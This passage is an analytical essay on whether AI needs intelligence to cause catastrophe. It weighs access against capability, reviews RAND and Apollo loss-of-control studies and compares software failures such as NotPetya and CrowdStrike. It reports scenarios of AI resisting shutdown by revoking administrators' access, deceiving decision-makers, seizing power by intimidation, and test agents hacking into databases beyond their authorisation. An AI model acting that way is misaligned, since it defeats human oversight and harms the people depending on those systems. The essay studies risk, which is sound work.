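- It can act quickly or stealthily enough to do the damage before anyone switches it off or reconfigures it.

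Wood deliberately leaves sentience and any academic standard of language understanding off his list. He writes "software" rather than "AI" because critics who deny that a system is intelligent can hardly deny that software exists and causes harm. But his list still requires intelligence, because anticipating people and countering them is a demanding ability that most ordinary software lacks.

A reader, Nikos Helios, replied that this ability might not be essential. A system could launch fifty plans at once and succeed if people failed to stop one or two of them. It would then rely on the number of attempts instead of foresight, as a virus does. The doomsday machine is a stronger counterexample, because it can't anticipate anyone and its builders understand exactly how it works. Wood's conditions fit a catastrophe in which software outmanoeuvres people, but software could cause other catastrophes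 without meeting all of them.

Sienicki and Sienicki are more careful about what is strictly necessary. They consider how much an AI system could do on its own in five respects, and write its potential for consequential action as

Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

Here C is capability and A is autonomy, the extent to which the system chooses and carries out actions with little human intervention. X is access to channels of influence outside the system. P is persistence, or how long the system's activity continues, and S is strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to adapt. The formula has no specified function *g* or scales for these quantities, so it can serve as a list of what to examine but not as a way to calculate a risk.

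They also say that not every route to catastrophe requires all five. A system with little autonomy could help a malicious user, and a single action with large consequences needs neither persistence nor strategy. Access comes closest to being necessary, since they hold that a system needs some channel of influence to affect anything outside itself. That channel may just be people who act on what the system writes.

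They say that whether superintelligence is required depends on the outcome. A system with limited abilities can have major consequences if people use it widely or give it a critical job. But they say this doesn't show that such a system could cause extinction, or the permanent collapse or disempowerment of humanity. Anyone who claims that would have to explain why safeguards failed and why the survivors could not recover.

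### Whether this is a risk from AI

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that it has much to do with AI. If engineers put a faulty program in charge of a dam, the danger comes from the dam and the engineers' decision, just as it would with a faulty mechanical switch. An essay in Breakthrough Journal (2026) makes the related argument that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the remedies are less novel than either alarmists or their critics suppose. Its two authors claim no special knowledge of AI and draw on careers spent largely on separating environmental risks from predictions of environmental apocalypse. They still think software could do "terrible damage" without being autonomous, let alone self-aware.

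The critic is right about the doomsday machine, which would be just as deadly if it ran on clockwork. The objection is less convincing for modern AI. Engineers can take a mechanical switch apart and list the ways it might fail, but they can't do this with a large neural network. One model can also serve thousands of organisations at once, so a single fault reaches all of them. And people give AI systems jobs they would never give a switch, such as advising patients, because the systems appear competent. In such cases, the system has the means to cause harm because it is intelligent or seems to be.

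If the critic is right, though, there is less need to wait for new science before acting. Backups, manual overrides and a second person's approval have long protected people from unreliable machines, and they work the same way when the machine is a language model.

### Obtaining and keeping means

Intelligence matters most when a system has to obtain the means to cause harm for itself, or keep them once people object. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown among the things AI would have to do much better before people could lose control of it. If a capable enough system could gain access for itself, people who say that only access matters have overlooked how a dangerous system would get much of its access.

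A system that causes a catastrophe needs to hold on to its means of doing harm only if the harm takes long enough for people to respond. When a program sends a wrong command to a power grid, for example, the damage may spread through the grid after the program has stopped, and the program doesn't have to outwit anyone for that to happen.

People can also supply the planning. An intelligence agency might have an AI system that is superb at hacking and persuasion but has no goals of its own. Officers would tell it which government to attack, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. Together, the officers and the system could be as dangerous as a system that planned for itself, and this arrangement could exist sooner because the AI would need fewer abilities. The *Breakthrough Journal* essay lists such misuse, by governments, criminals and others, among the more obvious risks of AI.

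Reliance on people has limits, however. A group of officers can direct only so many systems at once, and their messages leave evidence for investigators. Most people who want power also want other people to survive, at least so that they have someone to rule. The agency example therefore supports the possibility of catastrophe better than that of extinction. To kill everyone, a system would have to keep succeeding against billions of people trying to stop it, and it is hard to see how it could do that without either great intelligence or means like those of the doomsday machine.

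### Capability and power

Intelligence may also be much less useful for obtaining means than this objection assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change the world around it. They argue that humans owe their power more to tools and knowledge than to raw intelligence. They also write that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it harder to think clearly about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

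Grace makes the same point by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what earlier generations discovered and from institutions such as banks. An AI system as intelligent as Alice would likewise need a place in society before it could do much. It might get humanity's knowledge by reading the internet, which Grace guesses it would do better than people. But it would also need the right to own things, sign contracts or hold a job, and people could refuse to grant these. If AI systems work without pay and the profits go to their owners, even excellent work brings them little power.

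Grace adds evidence that intelligence gives people only a modest advantage over one another. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected representatives are slightly more intelligent than the public. But differences between humans may be a poor guide to systems far outside the human range. Stone Age people were more intelligent than other apes but had few of Bob's advantages, and their descendants built the society he depends on. Grace thinks AI systems might take power in the long run if nothing else about their situation changed.

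Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the disagreement with two versions of the causal chain from greater capability to loss of control. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who worry about superintelligence treat a more capable system as more powerful, or as certain to become so, and therefore concentrate on keeping control of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think capability automatically brings power, so they put more effort into the institutions and rules that come between the two. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society, and say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI.

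This fits well with the idea that people grant an AI its means of acting. A model that can design a drug affects nobody until a company makes the drug and a regulator approves it. Commercial pressure and the race between the US and China, which dkalish mentions, could speed up those steps, but people would still have to take them.

Intelligence is linked more directly to danger when a system gains access for itself. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, which the *Breakthrough Journal* essay describes, OpenAI's agents broke into outside databases during testing. No customer had deployed them, and their skill at hacking gained them access that nobody had meant to give. The essay blames poor security and the deliberate removal of safeguards more than any will of the agents' own. That partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because better containment would probably have kept the agents' capability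 from becoming power. But the containment had to withstand agents that were looking for a way through it, which the program that runs the dam does not do.

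## Scenario studies of what a catastrophe would require

Whether a dangerous AI system must be intelligent depends on what the catastrophe would require. To find out, an analyst can start from an outcome, ask what physical means could bring it about, and then ask who controls those means. For example, a country would lose electricity for a month only if most of its power stations or main transmission lines stayed out of action for that long. Grid operators control this equipment, so they would have to hand control to the AI system, or it would have to break in. It would also have to stop engineers from running the equipment by hand for several weeks, which is probably harder than causing the blackout.

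Other analysts work forwards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces the steps from a hazard, such as a model with a dangerous skill, to an event and then to harm. It also distinguishes harm that a model causes by succeeding at something people don't want from harm that it causes by failing at something they do want. A crude program can't carry out a difficult plan, but it can easily fail at an important job, so a catastrophe that could come from failure alone wouldn't require a capable AI.

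### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute it. The team counted only the death of everyone as extinction, not the collapse of society. They also left aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

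Vermeer and colleagues examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer thinks an AI that launched them all could kill a large part of humanity, but most likely not everyone. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Even if the AI aimed at the areas with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The warheads are also too few to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

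The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways in which AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately include AI in its launch decisions, which would grant it the means. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, through propaganda or false technical data, and so act through them. Or it could acquire the means itself by gaining unauthorised control of the systems involved. RAND found no plausible way for any of this to cause extinction, but a nuclear war that most people survived would still be a catastrophe.

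The other two cases came closer to refuting the hypothesis. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens, but an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. The team accepted this as an extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

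From these cases they drew four requirements. To cause extinction, an AI would need:

- an objective to cause extinction;
- control of the key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for manufacturing chemicals;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without human support, because it would still have survivors to deal with after society began to collapse.

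The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. People could simply give it control of physical systems. Persuading people and hiding from them would take considerable intelligence. To keep running without people, the AI would need machines that could run power stations and repair computers.

Vermeer says that none of the extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". This is strong evidence that a simple system could not cause extinction. A faulty program might start a nuclear war, but it would not then look for survivors. A program that released harmful gases by mistake would not hide the factories from inspectors.

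The finding that extinction is implausible unless someone seeks it has limits. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally", so the system could be created by accident even if extinction required intent. That intent could also come from a person who used the AI as a weapon. According to The Sociable, the report also warns that a collapse would leave the survivors more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. If an accidental war caused the collapse and a later disaster killed the survivors, nobody would have intended extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the finding.

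Most of the requirements for extinction do not apply to a lesser catastrophe. A system that misreads a radar signal can cause mass deaths without having an objective to kill anyone or being able to outlast the people who maintain it. If its operators trust it, it also doesn't need to hide or persuade anyone. It still needs control of something dangerous, or the attention of people who have that control. RAND's analysis is therefore consistent with the view that access can matter more than intelligence in a catastrophe short of extinction, but it counts against that view for extinction itself.

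### Whether RAND demands too much

Critics of the RAND study argue that an AI would not have to kill everyone directly. People who seize power usually do so by showing enough strength to make resistance look pointless, rather than by killing all their subjects. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity this way could then cause extinction at any pace and by any method. On this argument, RAND measured the wrong thing, because taking control of humanity requires far less than killing billions of people at once.

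By this argument, an AI would need fewer weapons but no less intelligence. In 1940 Germany also had an army in the Netherlands that could occupy the country after it surrendered. An AI would need some equivalent, such as robots or people who obeyed it, and would have to keep its power for years while its subjects looked for ways to end it. If the critics are right, RAND underestimated the danger from a highly capable system, but a crude system still could not govern anybody.

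The critics also doubt that the three cases cover what a superintelligence might do, since the team was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. No list of methods can be complete, so this is a fair objection to any claim that extinction is impossible. But most of the obstacles RAND found do not depend on the method. Whatever weapon an AI used, it would still have to kill people on remote islands and in submarines, and it would need electricity throughout.

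### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

The need to survive without people is also central to *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They wrote it after the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 30, 2023 called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. They disagreed, though they did not consider extinction impossible.

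The argument starts from how one species drives another extinct. It competes for resources, hunts or over-consumes the other species, or changes the environment so much that the other can't live in it. Superior intelligence is not the deciding factor. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them likely more intelligent than plants.

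Richards and his co-authors then ask what would have to change before AI could harm people in each of these ways. An AI can't compete with people for resources while people supply its electricity and chips. It could do without people only if machines ran the whole chain of production, including mines, shipping, chip factories, power plants and data centres. It can't hunt people unless someone gives it autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on how much infrastructure people build for it. The essay calls these developments checkpoints because each would be slow and visible, and people could intervene.

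The checkpoints are useful because they give people specific things to look for, such as a fully automated supply chain, which would be hard to hide. But people may not stop at a checkpoint even if they notice it, because companies automate factories and build data centres for profit, and each step may look harmless to the company taking it. The essay also considers whether an AI could manipulate people into building what it needs. It recommends investing in AI literacy and in defences against present-day scams, but these may not work nearly as well against a system far more persuasive than any scammer.

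Richards and colleagues also expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity, because it would recognise that it depends on people. They accept that an unintelligent system would not recognise this, so the argument offers no protection against one. They think AI could accidentally cause millions of deaths, for example through unexpected behaviour in an autonomous nuclear strike system, and that flawed AI of modest intelligence is more likely to do this than superintelligence. Like RAND, they distinguish extinction from mass death, which might require only a bad decision about which systems to connect AI to.

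### Degrees of loss of control

Whereas RAND's team developed its own scenarios, Stix and colleagues collected existing ones for Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). They searched 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in causal detail how an outcome came about, and kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost.

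They used the results to distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The deleted database and the unrequested purchase belong here.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

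Of the 12 scenarios, eight involved bounded loss of control and four involved strict loss of control. The Department of Homeland Security's 2011 threshold, about $1.4 billion after inflation, separates deviation from bounded loss of control. No scenario fell below it, and the team inferred that writers do not use "loss of control" for incidents as small as today's. The absence of smaller scenarios may only mean that scenario writers choose dramatic ones.

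The estimates depend heavily on assumptions. In one scenario, American utilities give AI systems control of the electricity grid, and the systems pursue the wrong target and impose blackouts. The team assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months, or about 82 million to 246 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 to $15,000 of lost value per megawatt-hour, the cost would be $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion. The table shows this estimate with five others. The last column gives each cost as a score from 0 to 100, calculated with the team's formula.

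| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Estimated cost | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks financial systems and steals billions | The amount stolen in the story | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes many people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs if one more US adult in 100 had an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems impose blackouts | Value of the missing electricity | $2.3 trillion | 84 |
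| Security software locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole United States | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| A pandemic kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $50,000 for each life | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Humanity becomes extinct | Average of an older estimate and the world's total wealth | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The scale is logarithmic, running from $1 at 0 to $550 trillion at 100, so each tenfold increase in cost adds only about seven points. The death of at least two billion people therefore sits less than five points below extinction, although humanity could recover from those deaths. Stix and colleagues call the units arbitrary and offer the graph as an experiment.

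Another weakness of the graph is that it uses the same cost for both axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), because the team could not estimate persistence separately. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph can't show an event that is severe but quickly over, or one that is mild but impossible to stop. The team thought the two measures were close enough for these 12 scenarios. The difference could matter for an accident involving a simple system, which might do enormous damage in an hour and then stop when someone unplugged it.

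At least four of the bounded scenarios start with access or control that people gave the AI. Utilities handed over the grid, organisations installed the security software, and users adopted the email assistant. In the fourth, a military AI misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, which leads to an arms race and frequent skirmishes. By contrast, the theft and pandemic scenarios depend on systems that plan in secret.

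The email assistant needs the least ability. It does harm slowly, by changing how people write to one another, and never has to escape. The security software goes further by treating attempts to shut it down as threats and revoking the administrators' access, but this might not take much intelligence either. Ordinary security software already locks accounts that behave suspiciously, and a badly written rule could lock the wrong ones. It would be much harder for the software to keep control of critical systems while a whole country tried to remove it.

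Stix and her co-authors also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or a plain malfunction. They argue that malfunctions would remain possible even if researchers solved misalignment. RAND's team thought extinction implausible unless some actor intended it. The two positions are compatible if malfunctions lead mainly to bounded disasters. Stix's team suggest there may be few ways to reach extinction.

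Other scales use "loss of control" differently. At level 5, the highest level in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures no longer work and people have few options for containing large-scale harm. That could describe a limited disaster as well as the end of humanity. A warning about "loss of control" is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies the degree.

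### One decisive event or accumulating damage

Most of these studies describe a catastrophe that people would recognise when it happened. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ends humanity's prospects. She contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

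The smaller disruptions are harms that researchers usually discuss as ethical or social risks, such as manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers. Kasirzadeh argues that these harms interact. Society may recover from any one of them, but together they can weaken markets, democratic institutions and people's trust in one another. A modest shock may then spread from one weakened system to the next.

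Suppose that AI-generated fraud leads banks to delay transfers for several days, while shops stop accepting cash because card payments are cheaper. Neither change is a disaster. But if the card network then fails for a week, people can't buy food. Ten years earlier, they would have paid in cash. An investigator would probably blame the card network, although the loss of the alternatives did as much to cause the crisis.

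This route requires very little of any single system. The fraud program doesn't plan to starve anyone and may have no information about card networks. It acts through the ordinary channels people use to communicate and pay, and the damage comes from widespread use. Chin explains that such outcomes are hard to foresee because, in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures can combine into a large one even when each part seems to work as intended. Stix and her co-authors likewise call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because people may not be able to say when they lost it.

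RAND's finding about intention does not rule out Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, because the hypothesis includes an unrecoverable decline that some people survive, so no system would have to hunt down the last communities. But it is hard to show that a collapse would be unrecoverable. The Black Death killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans, by the estimate Stix and colleagues use, and Europe recovered. Modern cities may be more fragile than medieval villages because they depend on distant suppliers for food and power, but survivors today would have far more knowledge to rebuild with. The hypothesis therefore makes a stronger case that AI could cause a catastrophe without being intelligent than that the catastrophe would be permanent.

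### How likely the scenarios are

None of these studies can establish how probable a catastrophe is. Stix and her co-authors decline to estimate the likelihood of any scenario, so their split of eight bounded and four strict scenarios does not mean that a third of losses of control would end in extinction. They acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented among the 12 because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

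A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance of happening. But many different scenarios may end in catastrophe. If there were twenty independent ones, each with that probability, the chance of at least one happening would be about 47%. Nobody knows how many such scenarios there are or how probable each step is, so this kind of analysis can support either a high or a low estimate of the risk.

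Exercises with human players have the same limitation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response. Such an exercise can show whether officials have workable options once a crisis has begun, but it takes the crisis itself as given.

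Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0% and 10%, and his team doubted that such figures were much use for policy. In September 2026 Axios reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. That phrase covers a chance of one in a billion as well as one in two. Richards and colleagues warn that if people treat extinction as infinitely bad, even the smallest probability will outweigh every other problem, much as in Pascal's wager about the existence of God.

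Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would limit the means available to a hostile AI, and would also help if the danger came from a government, a terrorist group or an accident.

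## Accidents and attacks caused by software without intelligence

Software without intelligence has already shut down hospital systems, grounded flights and disrupted share prices. Six cases between 1983 and 2024 resemble natural experiments, in which conditions vary without a researcher changing them. None of the programs could plan, so intelligence can't explain why some did more harm than others. The programs differed in how many machines they reached, how fast they acted, what privileges they had and whether anyone could stop them in time. The comparison is rough because several of these factors changed at once, and because people depended on computers far more in 2024 than in 1983.

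### Two worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released one onto the Internet, which was then a research network of just over 60,000 computers. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, the worm reached up to 6,000 computers, about one in ten, within hours. In testimony to Congress, GAO said the worm kept recopying itself and used up the machines' resources. It disrupted work at most of the country's major research centres, but university experts removed it from most sites within two days. The sites lost computing and staff time but suffered no permanent damage. GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have made the damage widespread.

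NotPetya, a worm released in June 2017, was built to do damage. It encrypted files and left computers unusable. It entered companies through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. The attackers had controlled the program's updates since at least April.

The best record of the worm's speed comes from a dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the judges of the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division describe how the worm entered through one server in Ukraine. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, before anyone could have read a warning and made a phone call. The total reached 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. The worm spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, and the judges noted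 no evidence that it had injured or killed anyone.

The NotPetya worm disrupted hospitals, where it might have harmed patients. The US Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), which charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, describes how the worm reached a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals through another infected organisation's network. For about a week, the health system lost the computer systems it used for surgery, radiology and cardiology.

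The attack cost three companies alone about $2 billion. Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. FedEx spent about $400 million on recovery, according to the indictment. The shipping company Maersk lost $250 million to $300 million, SecurityWeek reported, and had to reinstall software on 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The losses of Merck and FedEx, both American, together exceeded Stix and colleagues' threshold of about $1.4 billion for bounded loss of control. A program with no intelligence has therefore already done financial harm at the lower end of catastrophe, though its harm in lives did not reach that level.

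NotPetya also suggests that a system can gain access it was not given without being intelligent. At the Pennsylvania hospitals, it stole staff passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others. The people who wrote it used their intelligence to work out the method, and the program could then repeat it thousands of times without them.

### Identical software on millions of machines

The attackers behind NotPetya had to break into a company's update system, whereas CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused its outage with an update of its own. Its Falcon program protects computers from attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor everything and block harmful software early. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

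On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon software a file of new rules for detecting attacks. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one rule needed 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing piece. The faulty file belonged to a part of Falcon that matches patterns and is separate from its AI models.

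The mismatch had existed since February. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never tried to read it, and several updates went out without trouble. The company's tests used the same permissive setting and also missed the fault, which made the clean record misleading. Because every copy of Falcon had the same fault, the errors all came at once.

The CrowdStrike file was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In that time it crashed 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft count reported in The Verge's *Crowdstrike microsoft windows bsod outage*, or about 109,000 a minute. AP's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that the outage grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and disrupted hospitals and government offices. Withdrawing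 the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. By July 29, ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* notes, they did not use the file. This is the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, since the same company sent out updates on the same day and only the machines that used the faulty file failed. An airline that ran its check-in desks on Windows could have kept boarding passengers if its spare desks used a different operating system, but extra Windows desks would have failed too.

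Using a mix of software is not always safer, since an organisation with two systems has to maintain and defend both. Sending security updates everywhere quickly protects machines from new attacks, but CrowdStrike concluded that it should release such files in stages. If the company had first sent the file to one in a hundred of the machines that crashed, and then waited, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

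### Two failures in automated trading

On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the official report, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Such a rule is dangerous because frightened traders can raise the volume by buying and selling more quickly, which makes the program sell faster even if there are no more willing buyers.

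The program sold about $1.9 billion of contracts in 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy contracts and quickly resell them never held more than 6,000 in total, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell. The S&P 500 was down 4.35% on the day at 2:40 p.m. and 8.58% a few minutes later, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010), which regulate American share and futures trading. In their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the regulators counted over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

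An automatic safeguard at the exchange ended the fall by pausing E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, even though the selling program kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 3:08 prices had almost fully recovered. Researchers still dispute how much of the crash the program caused. The data company Nanex argued that the program only waited for buyers, but a later study found that half of its orders sold at whatever price was available.

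On August 1, 2012, a mistake in installing software nearly ruined Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. A technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A change made after 2003 had left this function unable to register when an order was complete, so the eighth server kept buying and selling while the other seven handled their orders correctly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, records over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, all from 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

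Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss was:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

That is about $170,000 a second. At this rate, stopping the system after ten minutes would have limited the loss to about $102 million and saved $358 million, and stopping it after five minutes would have saved $409 million. The true figures would differ, because the losses depended on how prices moved and what Knight got for the shares, but the order of magnitude is probably right. The average loss per trade was about $115. In the simple model of expected loss, the total was large because the system took an enormous number of bad actions before someone stopped it, even though each one lost little.

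Knight could have stopped much sooner if it had connected the $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up to a system that could block orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it owned and shares it owed. If these had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error, starting at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. Acting on them before the opening could have prevented the entire loss, but staff generally did not review messages of that type.

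Knight's staff had no procedure for disconnecting the faulty system and tried to repair it while it kept trading. They made the problem worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Its sensors had apparently picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed any. The Soviet government published no investigation, so what is known comes largely from later accounts by Petrov and other officers. If he had reported an attack, his superiors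 might still have waited for radar confirmation.

The warning system could send a message to officers but could not launch anything, so its error could become a disaster only if people believed it. The error caused no harm, although the potential harm was greater than in any other case.

Soviet engineers later automated more of the decision. Perimeter, a system that entered service in the mid-1980s, was supposed to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a bunker. The crew could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

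Perimeter is the closest known thing to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. The main difference is its human crew, who may be a weaker safeguard than Petrov was. Petrov could compare the satellite's warning with radar and report his doubts, whereas a crew that has lost contact with Moscow has nobody to ask and would already have received Perimeter's signal that the war had begun. If the sensors and communications failed together, perhaps in an earthquake, the crew might have no independent evidence that the alarm was false.

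### What made the damage large or small

| Case | Access | Speed and reach | Cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | A channel to officers, with no control of missiles | Five reported launches within minutes | None | An officer judged the alarm false |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Computers on a research network | Up to 6,000 machines within hours | Computing and staff time | Experts removed it from most sites within two days |
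| Flash Crash, 2010 | Orders to a futures market | $1.9 billion of sales in 13 minutes | A brief fall of 8.58% in the S&P 500 | A five-second automatic pause |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Orders to US share markets | Over 4 million trades in 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Staff stopped the orders |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Company networks, through an update and stolen passwords | 10,000 machines at Merck in 90 seconds; at least 64 countries | About $2 billion at three companies | Companies rebuilt their systems |
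| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | The core of Windows | 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes | Disruption to flights, hospitals and banks | Withdrawal of the file, then about ten days of repairs |

The share of machines that a program reaches is a poor guide to the harm it does. The Morris worm reached about 10% of the Internet but did no lasting damage, while CrowdStrike's file crashed less than 1% of Windows machines and grounded aircraft. The main difference is that by 2024 airlines and hospitals could not work normally without computers. Privileges also mattered, because if CrowdStrike's rules had run outside the kernel, the same mistake might have closed one program and left the computer running.

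NotPetya and the CrowdStrike file both arrived as automatic updates. An update channel gives whoever controls it immediate access to every customer, and it made little difference to a customer whether the sender was hostile or careless. Both updates also disabled machines too quickly for anyone to react. If the machines had failed one an hour, Merck or CrowdStrike would have had time to notice a pattern after the second or third.

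Having people in charge helped in 1983 but not at Knight. In 1983 the missiles would launch only if people acted, so Petrov's doubts were enough to prevent a launch. Knight's software kept trading until someone stopped it, and staff had to notice the problem, understand it and find the right switch while the firm lost $170,000 a second. A person is therefore a much better safeguard when a system needs approval to act than when someone has to intervene to stop it. Where approval would take too long, as in most share trading, an automatic limit is more realistic, and regulators have since relied on such limits.

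Physical separation also protected people. The satellite computers had no direct link to the missiles, and the Morris worm could not enter a computer that was not connected to the network. The Pennsylvania hospitals lacked this protection because they were linked to the infected organisation.

Backup methods limited the harm after a failure had spread. At Maersk, which carried roughly a fifth of world trade, staff handled 80% of the usual volume by hand while the computers were down. They improvised with WhatsApp and Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). This worked because the ships, cranes and experienced staff were still there. A company that had replaced those staff with software would have found it much harder to keep working, and a hospital has no manual substitute for a scanner.

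### Limits of the record

Six famous cases can't show how often software fails dangerously. Investigators wrote about them because the damage or danger was unusual, while millions of programs with wide access have run for years without incident. The cases also couldn't include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to investigate it. So the fact that people recovered from every known accident is weak evidence that they would recover from any accident.

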